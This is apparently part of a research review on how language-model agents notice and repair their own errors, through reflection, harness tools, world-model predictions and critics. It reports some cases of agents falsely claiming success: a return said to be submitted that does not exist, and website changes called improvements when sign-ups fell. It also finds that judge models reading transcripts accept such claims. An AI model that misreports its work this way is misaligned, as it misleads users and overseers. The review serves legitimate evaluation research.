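A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when the error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error but 28% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, even though the word gives no information about the error. Reasoning models, which are trained on text with many such second thoughts, had little or no blind spot.

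This weakens the sceptical argument, because a prompt can sometimes help a model use knowledge it already has. But planted errors are easier to recognise than a model's real ones. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. These figures are minimum estimates of how many errors the models knew enough to catch, and most of the errors remain unexplained.

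The prompts printed by Tao and colleagues describe the earlier answer as another annotator's, but the models still revised it badly. This also suggests that attributing a model's answer to someone else isn't enough when the model finds the error convincing.

### Telling an agent to reflect as it works

The experiments described so far involved single answers. *ReFlect* (Fan Huang, 2026) tested reflection during longer tasks. (Jie Huang wrote the 2023 paper, and ReFlect is unrelated to the ReflAct prompt described earlier.) In a pilot, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B each attempted 60 problems with three methods: answering directly, ReAct, and ReAct with regular reflection. The problems covered competition maths, logic, financial tables, scientific papers, software bugs and household plans.

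The reflecting version had to stop every three steps and work through a checklist. It noted what it had established, looked for contradictions and unsupported assumptions, considered whether it was on track, and decided whether to continue. Reflection never beat both of the other methods on any reported measure. Qwen got one of ten maths problems right when answering directly and Llama got two, but neither got any right with reflection.

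Of 100 reflection blocks that Qwen wrote, 90 were boilerplate, typically a statement that there were no contradictions and the run would continue. Every block was boilerplate in tasks on household plans, financial tables and scientific papers. Reflection changed the answer in one of Qwen's 60 runs, from one wrong answer to another, and in none of Llama's 60.

Llama mostly failed to follow the required format, with no proper reflection block in 85% of its runs, so its result is better evidence of how well it follows instructions than of how well it finds errors. The checklist also did some harm. In 23% of Llama's runs and 7% of Qwen's, the model got stuck repeating itself, often after generating a question about whether its answer was correct.

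The pilot tested 2024 models and scored their household plans by the actions and their order, apparently without a simulated house that could respond to a bad command. The agents therefore had little new evidence to reflect on. The pilot is strong evidence that agents can treat a fixed checklist as a formality, but weaker evidence about agents that get real feedback from their environment.

#### What the harness does instead

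A harness is the ordinary software around a model that decides when to call it and what to do with its output. Huang's first design kept a structured record of the agent's goals, assumptions and evidence, and had the model inspect it for problems. This design solved 15.0% to 18.7% of problems, compared with 15.0% when the model answered directly. On 84% of problems, the model meant to fill in the record extracted no evidence.

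The successful design uses seven tools instead of self-criticism. A program chooses the tool from features of the problem, such as a table or a list of logical rules. For maths, the model writes three short programs, and the harness runs them and takes the most common result. For logic, a program applies the rules. For household plans, a program tracks what the agent would be holding and where it would be, and requests a new plan if an action is impossible. This can catch a plan to put down an object the agent never picked up. Shinn and colleagues often found that agents in failed ALFWorld trials falsely believed they were holding such an object.

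Across six models, average success on five types of task rose from 25–35% to 41–56%. Much of this gain came from the household tool, which raised scores on household tasks from below 5%, when models answered directly, to 34–49%. Without the household tasks, the average change ranges from a gain of about 25 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to a loss of 1 point for Qwen. The average excludes software bugs because the harness checks only whether a patch has a valid format, not whether it fixes the bug.

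These results support moving work out of the model, but they don't show how much detecting errors helps on its own, because running a calculation in Python prevents arithmetic mistakes rather than detecting them. Huang also reports that various checkers accepted at least 76% of wrong answers. That figure is doubtful because it counts partly correct answers as wrong and stayed in the same range for a checker that was given the right answer.

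### What agents notice when the environment replies

An agent in an interactive task seldom reflects without outside information, because it reads the environment's response after each command. Even "Nothing happens" or an unchanged screen after a click is feedback, although nobody has scored the attempt.

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined how often agents recover from errors without help beyond such replies. They identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs on desktop and web tasks. Two language models proposed the labels, and three researchers checked every one. The agents recovered from 725 of the errors, including 54.8% of those on desktop tasks and 32.8% of those on web tasks, though a different model and agent did the web tasks.

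In one run, an agent searching for flights selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It recognised the problem two steps after selecting the wrong field and reopened the airline's site three steps later. This was slower than usual. When agents visibly recognised an error, they typically did so about one step after making it, and on desktop tasks they recovered from 73.3% of these errors within two more steps. The median time to full recovery was two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but the slowest recovery took 78 steps.

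Recovery rates depended heavily on the model. On desktop tasks where all three models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 52.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4%. The sceptics' results from single answers therefore don't directly apply to agents that act. But Duan and colleagues didn't compare runs with and without informative replies, so the replies are only the likely reason the agents recovered. The agents failed to recover from nearly half of all errors.

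Agents can recover from a mistake without reflecting on it. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the researchers couldn't identify a point at which the agent recognised its error. For example, an agent that keeps switching between two product pages may eventually buy the right product without saying that it was repeating itself.

### Which signals are enough?

A reply about one command can show a local mistake without showing whether the whole task succeeded. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the chance that an agent running on the same model had fixed a software problem. The models could read the finished code but had no test results. Across 100 tasks, GPT-5.2 Codex predicted an average success rate of 73%, when the real rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% when the real rate was 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted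 61% when it was 27%.

The reviewers also had trouble telling good patches from bad ones. Shown one of each, they would have given the good patch the higher estimate 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Estimates made before any code existed did slightly better, at 53% to 64%, perhaps because the task's apparent difficulty has less influence on the estimate once the reviewer sees a plausible patch. The differences are too small to be sure that the earlier estimates were better.

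As the runs went on, the estimated chance of success fell in 71% of GPT's cases and 97% of Claude's. It fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so an agent can't use its growing doubt to decide when to stop.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs made it less overconfident. Confident predictions of success for bad patches fell from 72% to 45%. With GPT, estimates fell equally for good and bad patches, so the instruction only made the reviewer more pessimistic. With Claude and Gemini, estimates fell more for bad patches, which suggests that the reviewer was detecting faults, though neither result is statistically significant.

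#### Reading the transcript compared with checking the world

Another model can read the transcript, but it may accept the agent's account of what happened. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines failures in which the agent claims success, such as telling a customer it has submitted a return when no return exists. The runs came from tau2-bench, the successor to Tau-bench, and covered eight model families. Agents made such claims in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks.

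The figure was only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer has some control over the system and can check its state, for instance by looking at the phone the agent is trying to repair. This fits the view that access to the real state prevents false claims, but telecom tasks also differ in other ways. Advani calls for tests in more settings of this kind.

Five models then read the transcripts and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Even with the full task specification, the best scored 0.65 at separating false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges gave too much weight to confident closing messages. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen, but it had been trained on transcripts labelled with the true outcomes, outside information that the judges didn't have.

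In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) varied what the judge could see. An agent repeatedly edited a website to increase sign-ups, and a simulator it couldn't access calculated how many visitors would sign up. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but sign-ups stayed level or fell in 56% of them. When a judge read the website's files and the agent's changes, 44% of the changes it accepted made things worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements.

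On a second task, where the files showed whether the work met the specification, the same judge accepted no failures. So the judge could read carefully, and it had trouble with the website because the files didn't contain the number of sign-ups. In another version of the website task, the agent learned only whether the simulator had accepted each change. It finished with an average of 110 sign-ups, compared with 113 when it also saw the numbers. With so few runs this is only suggestive, but a plain yes or no may be enough if it comes from a source that can measure the result.

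A useful signal must therefore depend on whether the action worked. Examples include a failed test, a database record, and, for the command that caused it, an error message. Another model's opinion of the transcript depends mainly on how the transcript reads, unless the transcript contains evidence of the outcome. Even signals like these can mislead, because tools fail and return bad data. Dong and colleagues note that training environments usually assume reliable replies, which leaves agents poorly prepared for unreliable ones.

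### Does a failed prediction count as an outside signal?

In a prediction check, the model makes the prediction and the environment provides only the observation. Comparing the two therefore can't add information about the world beyond what was already in the context, the action and the observation. By the sceptics' standard, the observation is the outside signal, and the agent would have received it without predicting anything.

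But a model can have a signal that it is wrong and not use it, as the experiment with "Wait" showed. The word made models use what they knew, though it contains no information about the error. A prediction might work similarly by directing attention to the part of the reply that matters, and it is more specific than a general instruction to check. Tao and colleagues point out that, in formal theories of belief revision, an agent revises its beliefs when it receives information that conflicts with them. A failed prediction provides such information, which an agent doesn't get from rereading an old answer unaided.

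None of these experiments tests whether making predictions helps agents notice more errors. In the desktop and web runs, agents already noticed many errors after about one step, so predictions could not have helped them notice those errors much sooner. In the flight search, the prediction "the departure field now shows SEA" would have proved false as soon as the agent typed the letters, but the agent recognised the problem at the next step anyway. Predictions could help more with errors the agent never notices.

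Whether the agent catches those errors depends on what it predicts. Suppose it submits a return request through a tool that replies "request received", but the system never creates the return. If the agent predicted only that the tool would accept the request, the prediction comes true and the agent misses the failure. If it predicted that the customer's order would now show a return, it has to open the order to check, and it finds no return there. Checking the second prediction takes an extra action, and the agent has to think of making that prediction when nothing seems wrong.

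## How accurate must a prediction be before it helps?

A prediction check may raise an alarm because the action is bad, because the agent is wrong about its surroundings, or by chance. An inaccurate predictor also adds false alarms.

False alarms can outnumber real ones because most actions are not mistakes. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, 10 of them mistakes, and its predictor flags all 10. If the predictor also flags 20% of the 90 sound actions, it raises 18 false alarms, and only 10 of its 28 alarms point to a mistake. If it flags only 1% of the sound actions, it raises about one false alarm, and about 10 of its 11 alarms point to a mistake.

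The size of a prediction error doesn't reliably distinguish a wrong action from a harmless visual change. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) tested video world models on a block-pushing task. With one model, a harmless change of colour raised the error by 0.050 over the scene's normal level, while giving the model the opposite of the real action raised it by only 0.003, even though the two changes altered the pixels by similar amounts. The total error was higher for the wrong action because moving scenes are harder to predict.

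Greater accuracy can make a prediction check miss mistakes. Suppose the agent is about to use the fridge from across the room. A perfect predictor would output "Nothing happens", the game would return the same message, and the check would find no mismatch. The check catches this mistake only if the prediction, like the agent, wrongly assumes the command will work. The perfect prediction is still useful if the agent reads it before acting, because the agent can then choose another command. Most of the evidence on accuracy concerns this second use, called lookahead.

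### WorldEvolver: using mismatches to correct the predictor

*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* describes a system called WorldEvolver. Before building it, the researchers ran a controlled test with a ReAct agent on Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google. They gave the agent no predictions, noisy predictions or perfect predictions, and counted how often its next action exactly matched a teacher's action in recorded trajectories. The agent matched the teacher less often with noisy predictions than with none, and most often with perfect ones.

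The evidence that noisy predictions hurt is more convincing than the evidence that perfect ones help. A recording contains the true next observation only for the action the teacher took. If the researchers used that observation as the perfect prediction, an agent that read "You pick up the apple" could infer the teacher's action from it. Matching the teacher is also not the same as finishing the task, since another action may work just as well.

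#### How it works

WorldEvolver leaves the weights of the agent and the world model unchanged. It improves predictions by changing what the world model reads.

1. The agent drafts an action.
2. The world model reads up to five similar transitions from its memory, along with a list of rules, and predicts the next observation.
3. If the world model is confident enough, the agent reads the prediction and may change its action. Otherwise the agent decides without it.
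4. The agent acts, and the system stores the old observation, the action and the new observation as a transition.
5. The system compares the prediction for the executed action with the real result, and writes new rules if they differ.

The comparison uses facts instead of raw text. A language model turns "The fridge 1 is open. In the fridge 1, you see an apple 1" into two facts, (fridge 1, is, open) and (apple 1, in, fridge 1). It does the same for the prediction, so a difference in wording alone shouldn't count as a mismatch.

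When the observed facts differ from the predicted ones, the model looks for something that the prediction wrongly changed and writes a general rule, such as "Examining an object does not move it." Each rule starts with a score of 1. With $n$ rules in memory, the score rises by $1/n$ when a later observation supports the rule and falls by $1/n$ when one contradicts it. The world model uses only rules with positive scores. If the list stays at 50 rules, a bad rule needs 50 more contradictions than confirmations before the world model stops using it, so it may cause wrong predictions for a long time.

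Confidence comes from the probabilities that the world model gave to the words (strictly, the tokens) of its own prediction. For a prediction $y_1, \ldots, y_n$, it is

$$q = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i)\right),$$

where $p(y_i)$ is the probability of each token given everything before it. The agent sees the prediction only if $q$ reaches a threshold, which the researchers typically set at around 0.99999.

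WorldEvolver uses the comparison from a prediction check only to improve later predictions, which the agent then uses for lookahead. A mismatch never prompts the agent to reconsider its plan.

#### Prediction accuracy

The researchers measured accuracy on 195 recorded trajectories from each of two environments. The table gives the share of observations that the world model with Gemma 4 26B predicted word for word.

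| What the world model could read | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Rules only | 7.5% | 2.7% |
| Past transitions only | 47.2% | 34.7% |
| Rules and past transitions | 52.9% | 51.6% |

Past transitions account for most of the improvement, and some of it probably comes from copying the game's phrasing. On a measure of word overlap, the model without memory already scored 35% on ALFWorld, so 3.6% understates how well it could predict the game. *MemWM* (2026) calls both measures insufficient and therefore scores predictions mainly on the state they describe.

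Choosing the right transitions also mattered. An older method reached only 20.1% on ALFWorld, even though the fixed library it searched contained the test trajectories from the start. It compared full descriptions of the situation, which are long and repetitive. WorldEvolver compares only the actions, and on ALFWorld it ranked the right transition first 78% of the time, compared with 53% for the older method.

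Similar actions can still have different results. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to put two soap bottles in a cart, and it tried the command "take soapbottle 2 from garbagecan 1". The most similar action in memory was a successful attempt to pick up soap bottle 1, so the world model predicted another success. The game replied "Nothing happens", perhaps because the agent was still holding the first bottle and can carry only one object. This wrong prediction is harmful as lookahead because it favors a command that fails, but in a prediction check it would expose the agent's mistake.

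#### Task success

The researchers then ran two kinds of agent, ReAct and ReflAct, on 134 ALFWorld tasks and 90 ScienceWorld tasks. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent solved at least once in five trials.

| Model and tasks | Agent | No predictions | All predictions | Confident predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, ALFWorld | ReAct | 23.9% | 24.6% | 26.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B, ALFWorld | ReflAct | 26.1% | 24.6% | 27.6% |
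| Gemma 4 26B, ScienceWorld | ReAct | 44.4% | 46.7% | 52.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B, ScienceWorld | ReflAct | 42.2% | 48.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, ALFWorld | ReAct | 49.3% | 43.3% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, ALFWorld | ReflAct | 50.0% | 44.8% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, ScienceWorld | ReAct | 65.6% | 62.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, ScienceWorld | ReflAct | 60.0% | 62.2% | 63.3% |

Showing the agent every prediction lowered success in four of the eight rows. Showing only confident predictions worked better than showing all of them in every row, and better than showing none in six. The largest gain over no predictions was seven tasks, and most gains were two or three, so chance could explain any single row. On the first trial alone, the Gemma ReAct agent solved 36.7% of ScienceWorld tasks with confident predictions and 28.9% without predictions, but on ALFWorld it did slightly worse with them (19.4%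 against 22.4%).

These changes are much smaller than the change in prediction accuracy. In a further experiment, clearing the memory before each trajectory cut prediction accuracy on ScienceWorld from 51.6% to 20.7%. Clearing it before each task in the planning test lowered success by only about one point, though the agents could still build up memory over their five trials.

One reason is that the agents seldom acted on the predictions they read. With Gemma, a visible prediction changed the drafted action on 5% to 17% of steps. A wrong prediction also does no damage if the agent ignores it or recovers after seeing the real result. In a related experiment, *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) found that training on deliberately wrong next observations greatly reduced prediction accuracy but lowered first-attempt success by less than three points.

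### What agents did with an exact simulator

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) removed prediction error by giving nine models that can read images an exact copy of the environment, where an agent could try out actions without affecting the real one. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake, finding objects in 3D rooms, moving blocks with a robot arm, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

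Each model attempted the tasks with no simulator, with an optional simulator, and with instructions to simulate before every real action. The second column gives the share of attempts in which the model used the optional simulator at least once.

| Model | Used the optional simulator | Success without it | Success with optional use | Success with required use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 27% | 22% | 4% |
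| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 7% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 53% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 22% | 37% | 33% | 24% |

Only the two GPT-5 models gained from optional access, and their gains were slight. Six models lost between 4 and 8 points. Attempts with more simulations also succeeded less often, though this may be partly because agents simulate more when a task is hard.

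To find out what went wrong, the researchers had GPT-4o compare attempts with and without the simulator and label the main reason for each change. Its labels matched human labels in 82% of the 60 cases the researchers checked. The most common problems in these tasks were repeating the same actions and planning over and over without making progress. Agents also misinterpreted the simulated results or lost track of the task.

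In a separate test on questions about images, the simulator was a video generator. Models often used it to confirm a guess they had already made. If the guess was wrong, the generator could still produce a plausible scene that matched the guess, which made the model more confident in the error. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several competing guesses and choosing the one that best fits the evidence.

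#### Two reasons for caution

Random variation may explain many of the individual changes. Qwen2.5-VL 72B used the optional simulator in only 0.3% of its attempts to find objects in rooms, yet 15.3% of those tasks went from failure to success and 15.7% went from success to failure. Changes in attempts that never used the simulator must have come from variation between runs or from the longer prompt that explained it.

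Requiring agents to simulate may hurt their performance largely because it uses up turns. In the paper's algorithm, each simulation counts toward the agent's limit of 15 turns. GPT-4o mini averaged 12.3 simulations in 14.4 turns when it had to simulate first, which would leave about two turns for real actions. That alone could account for most of its fall to 4%. The lost turns are a drawback of simulating too much, but they don't mean that the agent misunderstood what it saw.

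GPT-5's results on the two grid puzzles are more encouraging. With the optional simulator, its success rose from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban. The tests are small, but each move has a definite result that the model can easily read from the simulation. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may be better at deciding when to simulate.

### Scoring several imagined actions before choosing one

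A designer can avoid relying on the agent to decide when to simulate by making the comparison part of every step. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, do this with the following procedure, in which one language model plays every role:

1. It proposes up to eight possible actions.
2. As the world model, it predicts the next observation for each one, using the same two kinds of memory as WorldEvolver.
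3. As the evaluator, it gives each action $k$ a cost $C_k$ from 0 to 100. A low cost means that the action should make progress or reveal something useful.
4. A formula turns the costs into weights.
5. As the controller, it reads the actions, predictions and weights, then picks an action or writes a new one.

The weight of action $k$ is

$$w_k = \frac{\exp(-C_k/\lambda)}{\sum_j \exp(-C_j/\lambda)},$$

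where $\lambda$ controls how strongly the weights favour cheap actions. Suppose the evaluator gives "go to fridge 1" a cost of 10 and "cool lettuce 1 with fridge 1" a cost of 40. With $\lambda = 10$, the value used in the main experiments, the weights are 95% and 5%. With $\lambda = 50$, they are 65% and 35%. The controller picked an action with the highest weight in about four out of five decisions.

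This is lookahead, not a prediction check, because the real result only updates the agent's memory for later steps.

#### Results on one trial

| Model | Tasks | ReAct | WorldEvolver | Lu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | ALFWorld | 20.1% | 16.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | ScienceWorld | 31.1% | 32.2% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | ALFWorld | 14.9% | 24.6% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | ScienceWorld | 34.4% | 24.4% | 32.2% |
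| GPT-5.4 mini | ALFWorld | 38.8% | 24.6% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | ScienceWorld | 52.2% | 45.6% | 56.7% |

The gain of 45.6 points with Gemma on ALFWorld is large, but little of it comes from comparing imagined actions. When the agent proposed only one action per step, it still solved 60.4% of the tasks. With a single proposal, its weight is always 100%, so the controller gets no information from the evaluator's score. Considering up to eight actions added 5.3 points, or seven tasks, and considering up to 16 gave no further improvement.

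The ReAct baseline also looks broken. With Gemma, it solved none of the tasks that involved cleaning, heating, cooling or examining an object under a lamp, even over five trials. WorldEvolver also scored zero on all four types. These zeros suggest that the agent repeatedly got some necessary command wrong. Kim and colleagues' ReAct agent did far better with GPT-4o, a much older model, so the low score probably comes more from the prompt than from a lack of foresight.

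Lu and colleagues substantially rewrote WorldEvolver's ReAct prompt for their own agent. The new prompts include instructions to copy object names exactly, keep to the operation the goal requires, and avoid repeating a command that has just failed. These instructions could fix the missing commands without any predictions. Testing an agent with these prompts but no world model would separate the two effects, but the ablations don't include this test.

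Better evidence that the scores matter comes from raising $\lambda$ from 10 to 50, which makes the weights more equal. This cut ALFWorld success from 65.7% to 53.7% but hardly changed success on ScienceWorld. With the extra predictions, the agent takes about 13 times as long per step as ReAct.

WorldEvolver did worse than ReAct in four of the six rows. With Gemma on ALFWorld, it completed five fewer tasks, which could be chance, but with GPT-5.4 mini it completed 19 fewer. In its original evaluation, WorldEvolver roughly matched ReAct with GPT-5.4 mini when it withheld uncertain predictions. Together, the two papers give little reason to expect that better predictions alone will improve an agent.

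#### What the error bound says

Lu and colleagues prove a limit on how bad the chosen action can be at a single step. They imagine an ideal cost for every action, based on what it would really lead to. On average, the chosen action's ideal cost exceeds that of the best possible action by at most

$$\delta + \Delta + 2\epsilon + \lambda \log N.$$

- $\Delta$ is the gap between the best possible action and the best one on the list. If nobody proposes "go to fridge 1", accurate predictions about the other actions can't close this gap.
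- $\epsilon$ is the largest error in any estimated cost. It counts twice because a good action may look worse than it is by $\epsilon$ while a bad one looks better by $\epsilon$.
- $\lambda \log N$ is the price of spreading the weight over $N$ actions instead of putting it all on the cheapest.
- $\delta$ is the effect of the controller's final choice, compared with following the weights. It is negative if the controller corrects a bad set of weights.

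The bound depends on the error in the cost, not in the predicted text. A world model can get many details wrong without changing the cost, and an evaluator can assign the wrong cost to a result that the world model predicted perfectly. This helps explain why prediction accuracy and task success are only weakly related.

However, we can't derive a minimum accuracy from this bound. With $\lambda = 10$ and eight actions, its last term alone is about 21 points on a 100-point scale. The selection term $\delta$ also has no limit of its own, since it depends on what the controller does.

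#### Better prediction memory helped only one benchmark

The method has one memory for lessons about proposing and choosing actions, and another for the transitions and rules that the world model uses. Lu and colleagues tested Gemma 4 26B with each memory switched on and off.

| Memory in use | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 38.9% |
| Lessons about actions | 49.3% | 44.4% |
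| Memory for predictions | 68.7% | 36.7% |
| Both | 65.7% | 46.7% |

Used alone, the memory for predictions raised success by 12 points on ALFWorld and lowered it by 2.2 points on ScienceWorld. The ScienceWorld loss is only two tasks, and adding the prediction memory to lessons about actions gained two tasks there, so the ScienceWorld result is better evidence of no benefit than of harm. The lessons about actions lowered success by ten tasks on ALFWorld and raised it by five on ScienceWorld.

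In ScienceWorld, the agent may have been choosing from the wrong list of actions, which better predictions can't fix. In one example that fits this explanation, the agent had to "focus" on an object before picking it up. The ReAct agent skipped this step, but the agent with a stored lesson about it completed it. The estimated cost of picking up the object then fell from 40 to 10.

### When predictions are worth using

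#### The environment has to be predictable

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models exactly predict the next observation in five environments. These include TextWorld, a family of text games, and StableToolBench, which contains replies from many online tools.

| Predictor | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextWorld | WebShop | StableToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
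| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.7% | 56.8% | 17.7% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0% | 73.1% | 49.1% | 56.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on recorded transitions | 99.9% | 98.6% | 70.6% | 79.1% | 48.9% |

ALFWorld and ScienceWorld follow fixed rules, and a small trained model can learn them almost perfectly. But in those two environments, the world model also received a full description of the starting state. An agent that is still searching doesn't know what is inside a closed cabinet, so it can't expect 99.9% accuracy there. TextWorld's scores are low partly because the game can describe the same state in different words.

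Errors also accumulate when a world model predicts several steps ahead. If each step is right 53% of the time, independently of the others, all three steps of a three-step prediction are right only 15% of the time. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, reports that nearly perfect single-step accuracy can collapse over several steps. WorldEvolver and Lu and colleagues' method avoid much of this problem by predicting one step and then reading the real result.

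Li and colleagues tested longer predictions by letting agents complete whole tasks inside the trained world model, then replaying the same actions in the real environment. On ALFWorld, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as agents that worked in the real environment from the start. On WebShop, this relative success rate was 67%, mainly because the world model can't predict what a search will return. When GPT-4o started from real search results, its rate rose from 56% to nearly 100%. An agent can therefore reasonably predict what a button will do on a page it has already read, but not what an unfamiliar search will find.

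Prediction is especially useful just before an action that the agent can't undo. In another WebShop experiment, agents used the trained world model to predict whether a purchase would succeed, and kept shopping if the prediction was failure. With up to two checks, GPT-4 Turbo's success rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, GPT-4o's from 29.4% to 32.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 61% to 62%. All seven models improved, although allowing more checks didn't consistently help. The world model had been trained on both successful and failed purchases, so it may have helped mainly by judging whether the product was right.

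#### The agent needs room to improve, and the ability to use it

WorldEvolver's high-confidence predictions improved Gemma's results in all four settings but GPT-5.4 mini's in only two. GPT-5.4 mini can already infer what many actions will do, so the predictions help it less. The benefit also depends on the task. Both models already solved nearly all the ALFWorld tasks that involve moving one object, and WorldEvolver's clearest gains in ALFWorld came on tasks that involve moving two.

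A task can also be too hard for predictions to help. On ScienceWorld tasks about changes of state, such as boiling, every method scored close to zero. The researchers suggest that the relevant transitions were too rare for the memory to collect. In the WebShop experiment, GPT-4o mini, the weakest model, gained less than two points no matter how many checks it made. The exact simulator helped only the two GPT-5 models. Predictions seem most useful to an agent that still makes mistakes but is capable enough to act on a warning.

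#### Uncertain predictions should stay hidden

WorldEvolver's confidence scores are much too high. On ALFWorld, Gemma's average confidence was 0.99, but its predictions had an average word overlap of only 0.76 with the real observations. On ScienceWorld, the figures were 0.98 and 0.61. A designer therefore can't treat a confidence of 0.99 as a 99% chance that the prediction is right.

The scores still help rank predictions. Given two predictions of different quality, the better one had the higher confidence 66% of the time on ALFWorld and 70% of the time on ScienceWorld, compared with 50% for guessing. This was enough for the filter to improve every row of the WorldEvolver results. The researchers chose the thresholds from recorded predictions, without using results from the planning tasks.

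A filter can also act earlier. Holt and colleagues, for example, test learned facts before the world model can use them. Neither approach catches all of the model's confident errors. Some commercial models don't provide token probabilities, so a designer using them needs another measure, such as whether several predictions of the same action agree.

An agent could use the world model's confidence in a prediction to decide how seriously to take a mismatch. Finding a cabinet empty matters little if the model had low confidence in its prediction of the contents, but if it predicted with very high confidence that the lettuce would be cold, the agent should investigate a "Nothing happens" response immediately. WorldEvolver already records the confidence and the mismatch at each step, so researchers could test this rule without building a new system.

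## Does noticing an error lead to a better next action?

An agent that correctly notices a mistake may still fail to fix it. It may repeat the failing command, change something irrelevant, or find that the damage is permanent. So an accurate check may not raise the success rate. A false alarm can also make the agent abandon a plan that was working.

### The net effect of a check

Suppose that a share $e$ of runs would fail without the check. The check flags a share $d$ of those, and the agent turns a share $r$ of the flagged runs into successes. The other runs, a share $1-e$, would have succeeded anyway. The check wrongly flags a share $f$ of them, and the interruption spoils a share $b$ of the ones it flags. The success rate therefore changes by

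$$\Delta = e\,d\,r - (1-e)\,f\,b.$$

With $e=0.3$, $d=0.8$, $r=0.3$, $f=0.2$ and $b=0.5$, 300 of 1,000 runs would fail without the check. The check flags 240 of these, and the agent rescues 72. The check also interrupts 140 of the 700 good runs and causes 70 of them to fail. The net gain is two successful runs per 1,000, even though the check catches 80% of failures.

Setting $\Delta$ to zero gives the repair rate at which the check breaks even:

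$$r^* = \frac{(1-e)\,f\,b}{e\,d}.$$

In the example, $r^*$ is 0.07/0.24, or about 29%. Perfect detection would raise the gain from two runs to 20, but halving the false alarms would raise it to 37. If the agent improves until only 10% of its runs fail, with the other rates unchanged, $r^*$ exceeds 100%, so the check does harm even if the agent repairs every failure it catches.

The formula covers both retrospective reflection and prediction checks. For a Reflexion agent, $f$ is zero when a reliable outside signal reports the failure and positive when the agent has to judge for itself. For a prediction check, $f$ includes harmless surprises, such as an empty cabinet. The check also runs at every step, so small error rates add up. If steps are independent and each has a 2% chance of a false alarm, 45% of good 30-step runs will be interrupted by at least one false alarm. These interruptions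 may do little harm if the agent only rereads its situation and carries on.

An agent can also repair an error and still fail the task. In the recorded desktop and web runs that Duan and colleagues examined, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Easier tasks may account for part of the difference, but one remaining error can clearly be enough to make a run fail.

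### An accurate critic that lowered success

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic that predicts whether an agent's run will fail. On tasks it hadn't seen, the critic ranked an example from a failing run as riskier than one from a successful run 94% of the time.

When the critic estimated a chance of failure above 60%, the system interrupted the agent, up to three times in 15 actions. One version undid the latest action and let the agent try again. The other kept the action and added a warning that it might lead to failure. The researchers ran each version with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence, for a total of four setups per agent. The last two columns give the change in percentage points.

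| Benchmark | Agent's model | Success without critic | Best version | Worst version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen3 8B | 57.0% | −2.3 | −7.3 |
| HotpotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 0.0 | −3.6 |
| HotpotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | −25.5 | −29.3 |
| GAIA | Qwen3 8B | 18.9% | −4.4 | −10.0 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | −3.3 | −11.1 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | −30.0 | −34.5 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3 8B | 5.8% | +2.8 | +1.1 |
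| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | +1.1 | −1.3 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | +0.5 | −0.8 |

No version beat the unassisted agent on HotpotQA or GAIA. On ALFWorld, these agents failed almost every task, so interruptions could turn few successes into failures. Even there, only Qwen's best gain is clearly more than noise.

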